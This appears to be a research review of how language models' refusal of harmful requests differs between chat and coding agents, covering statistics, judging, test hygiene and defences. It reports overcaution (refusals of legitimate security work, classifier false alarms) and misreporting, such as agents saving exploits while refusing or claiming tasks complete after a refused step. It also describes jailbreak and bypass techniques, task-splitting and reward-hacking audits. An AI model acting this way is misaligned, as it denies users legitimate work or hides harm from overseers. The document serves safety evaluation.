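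The harness also affects a model's skill at completing tasks. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. A better harness could likewise raise the attack success rate without changing how often the model refuses. *AgentHazard* (2026) reports higher attack success for the same models in the harnesses OpenClaw and IFlow than in Claude Code, but the difference could come from refusals, skill or both.

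### A worked example with 200 requests

Imagine that an evaluator puts 200 harmful requests to one model in chat and in a coding agent, with these results:

| | Refused in agent | Not refused in agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Not refused in chat | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 200 |

The model refused 180 of 200 requests (90%) in chat and 125 of 200 (62.5%) in the agent, so the refusal gap is 27.5 percentage points. Of the 180 requests it refused in chat, it failed to refuse 60 (one third) in the agent.

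The gap depends only on the requests with different results in the two settings. Let $b$ be the number refused only in chat (60) and $c$ the number refused only in the agent (5). The 120 requests refused in both settings add equally to both rates and cancel out, and the 15 refused in neither add nothing. With $n$ requests in total,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{60 - 5}{200} = 27.5\%.$$

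Could this be chance? If the setting made no difference, a request with two different results would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. For 65 tosses, the expected number on each side is 32.5, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{65}/2 \approx 4.03$. The observed 60 is 27.5 above the expected number, or about 6.8 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance:

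$$\chi^2 = \left(\frac{b - (b+c)/2}{\sqrt{b+c}/2}\right)^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{55^2}{65} \approx 46.5.$$

The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance in only 5% of tests, and 46.5 in about one in 100 billion. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* applies the same test to its 1,040 pairs. With fewer than about 25 unequal pairs, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

The statistic doesn't measure how large the gap is, so the evaluator should also report a confidence interval. The standard error of the gap is

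$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{65 - 15.1}}{200} \approx 3.5\%,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 34 points.

Reports should include all four counts, because the two refusal rates don't determine them. Refusal rates of 90% in chat and 62.5% in the agent could come from 55 requests refused only in chat and none refused only in the agent, or from 75 refused only in chat and 20 only in the agent. The statistic would be 55 in the first case and 31.8 in the second, and the failure rate among requests refused in chat would be 31% in the first and 42% in the second.

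That failure rate can also be misleading when a model's refusals are partly random. If a model had a 90% chance of refusing each request, independently in each setting, it would fail to refuse 10% of the requests in the agent that it had refused in chat, even though the gap was zero. Gupta and colleagues use this rate as their main measure, so some of their smaller values may partly reflect randomness. Running the chat condition twice gives a baseline. If the model fails to refuse 9 of the 180 requests on the second chat run, about 9 of the 60 failures in the agent would probably have happened in chat too.

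### Repeated runs and batches

McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent. Suppose the 200 requests were 40 requests, each worded in five ways, and the model treated all five wordings alike. The unequal pairs would then count as 12 against 1, and the statistic would fall to $11^2/13 \approx 9.3$. The gap would be the same size, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

Batches like those in the Copilot study cause the same problem. The simplest fix is to run every request in a fresh session with a clean copy of the workspace. If the test has to use batches because real users work that way, the evaluator should assign requests to batches at random and treat the batch as the unit of analysis.

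Repeated runs of a request aren't independent tests either, but they help because a model can refuse once and comply the next time. An evaluator can calculate the share of runs refused for each request in each setting, then compare those shares across the 200 requests. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator can use a clustered bootstrap, which involves drawing whole groups of related requests at random with replacement, recalculating the gap between the settings, and repeating this thousands of times. Gupta and colleagues did this with 128 groups of related prompts, instead of treating their 384 harmful requests per model as unrelated.

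The rule for combining runs matters as well. For single requests, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* mainly reports the share with a harmful answer in at least one of three runs. That describes a user who keeps trying, but it inflates differences between low rates. If a model gives a harmful answer in 5% of chat runs and 10% of agent runs, the chance of at least one in three independent runs is

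$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.90^3 \approx 27\%.$$

A difference of 5 points grows to 13. The average over runs is the better main result, with the chance of at least one success reported beside it.

### Scoring the whole run

In a coding agent, the evaluator has to examine the reply, every file the agent created or changed, and every tool call with its arguments. This includes files the agent later deleted and calls it made before refusing. The GAP benchmark, for instance, scores the text and the tool calls separately, so a forbidden call is still counted when the text is a refusal.

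Sorting runs into four outcomes is more useful than recording only whether the model refused. The model may refuse before doing anything harmful, refuse after doing part of it, try and fail, or fulfil the request. JAWS-Bench's four measures similarly separate whether an agent agrees to help from whether its code runs. For the paired test, the evaluator has to decide in advance how to count a late refusal. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the harm was already done.

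A model's inability to do a task is easy to mistake for refusal, particularly in chat. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Gemma-4-12B declined 82% of harmless requests in plain chat, and more than half of those replies gave missing tools as the only reason. Counting those replies as safety refusals would inflate the gap between refusal rates in chat and in the coding agent. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores safe refusals and inability separately.

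A coding agent can also cause harm by accident. SABER includes ordinary tasks in which the danger comes from the project, not the request. Of 6,015 harmful runs, 47.7% came from misunderstanding the task and 25.1% from carrying out an operation that the context should have ruled out. These accidents belong in a safety report, but they are not refusal failures.

### Checking the judge against people

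Few evaluators can read thousands of agent runs, so most use a language model to judge them. Searching for refusal phrases such as "I can't" is cheaper but unreliable. Gringras rescored responses that way and found that the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Language models make errors too, and these can produce a gap where none exists. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Applied to refusals, its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the judge will report on average

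$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests in both chat and the agent, and the judge's specificity is 95% in both. The judge recognises 98% of refusals in chat but only 85% in the agent, where a refusal may be one sentence in a long log. The measured refusal rates will be 79.4% in chat and 69.0% in the agent, an apparent gap of more than 10 points. Putting each setting's own sensitivity and specificity into the formula gives 80% for both.

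The evaluator therefore needs human labels from both settings. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise argues that researchers comparing models shouldn't assume a judge makes the same errors on each. From a hundred labelled refusals per setting, the evaluator could estimate a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of 3 points, which is precise enough for a gap of 27.5 points but not for one of 5.

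A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on which responses people check. Saha and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 random artefacts and found three mismatches, all involving a verdict of "unclear". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Its human labels covered only responses to attacks that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left many hard cases. Judges may still be useful on ordinary responses, but a high score on easy cases is weak evidence of accuracy on borderline ones, so the human sample should include plenty of both.

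Agreement between two models is a weaker check. Gupta and colleagues compared their refusal judge, Claude Opus 5, with Claude Fable 5 on 538 responses, and the two agreed on 97.4%. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes.

Where possible, human raters should not know which setting a response came from. Gringras removed traces of the harness before scoring. Removing them is harder with a coding agent, but an evaluator can at least extract the harmful passage from a file and show it in the same layout as a chat answer.

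### Fixing the versions

A model or harness can change during a test. Gringras discarded 2,000 responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Every record should therefore include the model that actually answered, the harness version and the date.

Evaluators can keep a harness on one version if it runs on their own machine. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of whether coding agents respect access rules, used version 2.1.206 of Claude Code, with one exception. Claude Opus 5 came out later and did not work with that version, so the researchers ran it on version 2.1.220, recorded the change and excluded the failed attempts from the scores. Evaluators have to set the version explicitly. Meridian Labs' *Agent Scaffolds*, for example, warns that its set-up for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, looks up the latest release at the start of each run unless the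 evaluator specifies one.

Outside evaluators can't stop a hosted product such as Copilot from changing during a test. The Copilot study recorded versions and dates, but its sessions ran from April to June 2026. If the chat runs came first and the agent runs later, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for a refusal gap. An evaluator can reduce this risk by running all conditions for a request close together, in random order, and by running a small fixed set of requests at both the beginning and the end. If the results on the fixed set differ, the product may have changed.

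### Public tools for running the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a framework for testing models, with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* adds Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, and can run either with any model. An evaluator can therefore test the same model in plain chat and in two real coding agents, with the same logging throughout.

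The software that connects a model to a harness can also introduce differences. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes a bridge that withholds web search and some other tools by default. It logs a warning when it does, because testers could otherwise mistake a missing tool for a model declining to use it. The bridge also ignores the harness's settings for things like randomness and reasoning effort. This lets chat and agent share one configuration, which helps a paired test, but the agent may then behave differently from the product customers use. Claude Code sends some background work to a smaller model, and the bridge redirects that work to the model being tested by default.

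Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs audits inside Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with one model playing the user. Its built-in scenarios cover problems such as sabotage and reward hacking, not refusals, but evaluators can supply their own. Because the model playing the user adapts to each reply, two conversations will rarely match, so Dish is better suited to finding failures than to measuring the difference between chat and a coding agent.

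According to Anthropic, Dish makes audits far more realistic because it gives the model the harness's real system prompt and tools. In a paired test, the conditions also need to look equally realistic, or suspicion that one is a test could itself produce a gap between them. Using the same project files in most of the ladder's conditions should help, though the bare chat condition will still look artificial.

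*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how hard it is to tell audits from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average score in audits for reward hacking from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change the rate of hacking. That is mildly reassuring, but refusals may be more sensitive to realism, because an obviously harmful request suggests a test. Evaluators could score the realism of the chat and coding-agent tests and check whether the gap in refusals shrinks when both look equally real.

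### Handling harmful outputs and disclosing results

A successful test produces harmful text and possibly working malware, so the agent should run in an isolated container with no network access and with simulated services. The container alone may not be enough, because some tools, including web search, run on the model provider's computers and can reach the internet regardless of the container's rules. UK AISI also warns against running adversarial models with the version of its bridge that operates outside a container, because that version gives the agent access to the host's files and network.

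The evaluator should run generated code only when the research question requires it. Only the people who score the outputs need access to them, and the team should decide beforehand how long to keep them.

It is also sensible to get the provider's agreement before starting. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. A suspension halfway through a paired test leaves some requests with a result in only one setting, and those may well be the most harmful ones.

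An evaluator who finds a large gap should tell both the model's developer and the maker of the harness before publishing, because either may be able to reduce it. The harmful outputs and the exact prompts that worked should stay private, as in the Copilot study, though vetted researchers could receive the prompts for replication. The evaluator can publish most of the rest: the four counts for each comparison, the versions and dates, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and the legitimate tasks.

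The analysis plan should be public before the test begins. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and listed 29 choices that could affect the results, such as which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. For a test of refusals, the plan should cover choices such as how to count late refusals, failures from inability, and blocked requests, since each can change the gap between chat and agent by several points.

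## Defences and their cost to legitimate work

An evaluator can test a defence with the same paired design, running harmful requests and matching legitimate ones with the defence on and off. Trials often include only the harmful requests, so an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Safety instructions in the harness

A harness maker can add a safety instruction to the system prompt without retraining the model. In the revised JAWS-Bench paper, Saha and colleagues told the agent to examine the user's request and then the workspace, and to refuse if the task or the finished code could cause harm. They tested this on the multi-file projects with one model from each of five families. Compliance fell by about 19 to 43 percentage points for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B.

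Even after large drops, the models still complied with many of the tasks. Mistral Large's compliance fell the most, from 75% to about 32%. GPT-4.1 started at 97% and DeepSeek-R1 at 93%, so after their smaller drops both must still have complied with about half of the tasks or more. The trial doesn't show whether Qwen3 overlooked the harm or noticed it and carried on.

Every project in the trial was malicious, so the instruction's effect on legitimate work is unknown. It could disrupt that work considerably, because it requires the agent to refuse if the result "could be a security risk", which a cautious model might apply to a network scanner or a deliberately insecure practice website. Other wording may disrupt legitimate work less, since Claude Code's mitigations raised both refusals of malicious requests and success on legitimate ones.

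Safety wording also helped in the GAP benchmark and the dual-reasoning experiments, but in Wu and colleagues' tasks a safety reminder made no real difference to how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved as an agent. These mixed results are consistent with the conclusion of *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) that instructions alone are not safe enough.

### Checks on each step

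A request to collect, compress and upload some files could describe a backup or a theft. The difference may only become clear when the agent issues the upload command, which names the destination. A guardrail that checks each step can therefore catch a theft that a model deciding from the prompt alone would miss.

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, tested checking each step on nine agents in OpenHands. They wrote about 2,200 cybersecurity requests that would do real harm but didn't state a harmful purpose, and used several language models to confirm that the requests were still harmful. Checking each step detected significantly more of the harmful cases than refusal based on the prompt alone, but it still missed a non-trivial share. Results varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a guardrail that works for one kind of attack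 may do poorly on another.

The model then had to imagine its actions and their likely consequences before doing anything. This dry run recovered a meaningful part of the guardrail's advantage without executing any commands, so some failures came from not thinking ahead rather than from missing information. But a dry run can't reveal what a file contains before the agent opens it.

Checking every step also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a guardrail wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, the chance that it interrupts a legitimate task of 50 steps is

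$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. A guardrail for long tasks therefore has to be much more precise than one that checks a single prompt.

A defence's cost to legitimate work also depends on what the agent does after a false alarm. *AgentGuard* (2026), which learns guardrails from coding-agent runs that went wrong, separately scores how an agent handles unsafe steps and how it handles legitimate ones. To pass the legitimate part, an agent that blocks an unsafe step must still complete the work that remains possible. This penalises an agent that abandons a whole project because of one bad command.

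Having a person approve each step would avoid automated false alarms, but *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* points out that it would remove the advantages of using an agent. It also wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse, since the user would approve the harmful steps. The paper also warns that the same tricks might work on a second AI system used to check the first.

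### Inspection of written files

Another option is to inspect the files the agent has written, rather than the conversation, before anyone runs or shares them. This would catch an agent that refuses in its reply after saving a working exploit, as happened in some MobileCybench runs.

The construction of JAWS-Bench offers some indirect evidence that inspection can work. Saha and colleagues put 182 generated projects through a structural analysis, an automated malware service called VirusTotal Code Insight, and a manual review, and kept 180. A separate checker could therefore recognise nearly all the projects as malicious, yet agents later agreed to complete them 84% of the time. However, these were whole programs designed to be malicious, and the check included no harmless projects, so it did not measure how often the service raises false alarms.

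A malware scanner would miss most of the output in the Copilot study, because text such as a guide to smuggling cash is harmless as code. Catching it would take a text classifier that reads comments, strings and data files. Such a classifier would probably also flag the chess forum's file of abusive test sentences, unless it could account for the file's purpose. Inspecting files also can't stop a harmful tool call that leaves nothing in the workspace.

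### Review of the whole session

Kumar and Maple criticise safety tests that judge one prompt and one response in isolation, and the same criticism applies to defences that work the same way. A reviewer who sees the whole session can notice that a series of ordinary engineering requests has produced a collection of harmful answers. No one is known to have tested such a reviewer on the Copilot workflow.

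Attackers can also split an attack into harmless-looking steps. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight attack tasks suited to novices and divided each one this way to test whether models would help with the steps. If an attacker sends the steps in separate sessions, a review of any one session will miss the pattern.

A company has to keep records to detect misuse across sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would retain all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This creates problems even for users whose requests are never blocked. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained its private questions. Reviewing records afterwards also cannot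 undo an action, though it can lead to a ban or a better classifier.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's best-documented product defence is the set of classifiers it released with Fable 5 in June 2026. These smaller AI systems look for dangerous requests and outputs in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Claude Opus 4.8 originally handled all flagged requests, but Opus 5 later took over the biology ones.

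The classifiers work in Claude Code as well as in chat. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Moving a request from chat into a file shouldn't be enough to avoid them, so they could plausibly narrow the gap between chat and coding agents on the topics they cover.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

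| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, delivering malware by phishing | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

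These cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware or most of the subjects in HarmBench and AdvBench. For those, a coding agent still depends on the model's own refusals and any other filters.

The evidence that the classifiers stop attacks is fairly strong. At launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak (a method that removes the safeguards for all kinds of requests), although UK AISI made progress towards one.

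Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. All the other models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the classifier blocks something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

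False alarms are partly deliberate, because Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through. At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of those sessions were probably legitimate. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is malicious and that the classifiers flag 50 sessions (5%), including the malicious one. Then 49 of the 50 flagged sessions, or 98%, are legitimate.

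Rates were much higher in some technical work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects the experience of independent evaluators. On Artificial Analysis's set of ten tests, Fable 5 handed over about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8, and most of those tasks were science questions. It handed over about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and at Vals AI it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmarks contain more difficult science than ordinary use does, so these figures aren't estimates of what a typical customer would see. But some false alarms were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch shortly after launch. Fable 5 was answering it normally within days.

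Anthropic has since reduced the blocking. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that switches on biology requests fell by about 85% after an August update, though professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still triggers them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards equally robust, which matters because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks less.

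Passing a wrongly flagged request to another model disrupts legitimate work much less than refusing it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56% when each flagged question counted as a failure. Claude Code switches models automatically by default, but a coding agent built on Anthropic's API may stop in the middle of a job unless its developer has set up a fallback.

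Anthropic initially planned to lower the quality of answers, without telling the user, when requests seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. It switched to visible fallbacks the day after launch, following protests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden degradation is especially damaging in coding, because a developer can't tell deliberately weakened code from an ordinary bug.

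### Refusal training on agentic tasks

Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests in the settings where it currently fails to do so. The model then applies what it has learned to everything in its context, without a separate checker. In the ToolEmu experiment, most of the gain from such training survived later training for helpfulness. This is encouraging, but the experiment dealt with careless actions, so the result may not carry over to malicious requests.

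Refusal training with tools also needs legitimate tasks in the same format. If every training example with tools and security vocabulary ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse security work in general. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 showed this kind of tradeoff.

### Refusals of legitimate security work

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from people defending computer systems. They analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from a US college competition in which students protect live systems against professional attackers. Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%.

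The rates were highest where the students most needed help, at 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a system) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The rate for log analysis was zero.

Campbell and colleagues searched the responses for typical refusal phrases, and also counted advice to consult a professional and generic guidance without usable details as refusals. Some of the 43.8% may therefore have been cautious answers rather than outright refusals, though such answers give little help to a defender in the middle of an attack.

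Students who said they were authorised met more refusals:

| Requests | No authorisation stated | Authorisation stated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 28.7% | 50.0% |

The 50% figure is the most striking and the least reliable. Requests with such words had an overall refusal rate of 30.5%, so the share of them that stated authorisation must be about

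$$\frac{30.5 - 28.7}{50.0 - 28.7} \approx 8.5\%.$$

The published averages also imply that only about 120 requests contained such words. The 50% therefore comes from roughly ten requests, five of which the models refused.

The difference between 21.8% and 11.6% rests on a larger sample, but students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous. To check this, the researchers removed the claim from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they reran only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and it could have fallen even without the rewording because a model sometimes answers on a second try what it first refused. Repeating the refused requests unchanged would show how much of the drop came from the wording.

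Campbell and colleagues didn't test any agents, but they expect refusals of legitimate work to be a worse problem for autonomous agents, which can't easily rephrase a request and may report a task as complete after a refused step. Newer models succeed on most of the legitimate tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code test, but even verified researchers still met refusals in MobileCybench.

### Judging requests by their technical content

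If models react badly to statements about purpose, one remedy is to ignore those statements. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a request to search cloud storage for files that may contain passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. It reports that three frontier models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the actions were identical.

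Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five properties instead:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the response would contain
- how much it could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make similar requests

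A response is most useful to an attacker when it greatly increases the chance that a very harmful attack succeeds. Its value to defenders depends on how much it helps each of them and how many of them need it. A company can weigh its usefulness to attackers against its value to defenders and set its own thresholds.

Making a program start automatically is the same technique on a Windows computer and on a Cisco network device, and standard lists of attack methods put both in one category. In Linder and colleagues' ratings, the Cisco request is riskier, requires more expertise and is less common among legitimate users, so a company could reasonably refuse it and allow the Windows request.

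Applying the framework is harder. Experts disagreed about some ratings, such as the expertise needed to extract data from a particular Windows file, and the researchers call estimates of legitimate use highly subjective. One of their example policies permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Read literally, it would block a request to convert a folder of images, because the researchers rate that task as having negligible defensive benefit. A separate step must first identify which requests are about cybersecurity, and mistakes at that stage will still produce false alarms.

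The researchers acknowledge two further limitations that matter particularly for coding agents. The framework rates each request separately, so an attacker can split a job into parts that each look minor. It also rates explaining an action the same as carrying it out.

### Whether the same words deserve the same answer

Linder and colleagues treat different answers to the same technical request as an inconsistency to remove. But what a user writes about purpose can be evidence. If $E$ is a statement or some other piece of context, then

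$$\text{odds of malice after } E = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{malicious})}{P(E \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

Suppose that one in 100 people who ask for a certain network scan is an attacker, and that 60% of attackers but only 20% of defenders say they have permission. Claiming permission triples the odds that the person is an attacker, from 1:99 to 3:99. A model could therefore be right to become slightly more suspicious of people who make the claim, even though it would be wrong about every student in the competition. But 97% of the people who make the claim would still be defenders, so the added suspicion justifies a refusal only if the scan could do serious harm.

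An admission of bad intent is different, because legitimate users almost never make one. Refusing someone who announces that they are stealing passwords therefore hardly affects defenders' work. Careful attackers will leave the admission out, so models still have to judge most cases by their technical content. In Irregular's example, the compliance is more worrying than the difference between the two answers.

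For high-risk security work, Anthropic similarly distinguishes legitimate from harmful use by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A verified account is much better evidence of identity and authorisation than a sentence in a prompt. Linder and colleagues also suggest giving verified users wider access, which would mean that identical requests get different answers depending on the user.

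For the same reason, the right refusal gap isn't always zero. A coding agent might be right to refuse to run an attack that a chat assistant would explain to a student, because the agent would be acting on a real system. It might also be right to help with a request that would look suspicious in a chat without context, if the project shows what the code is for. But as with the chess forum's test sentences, project files are only weak evidence of purpose. The fact that usable cash-smuggling instructions would go in a test file is no reason for the model to change its answer.
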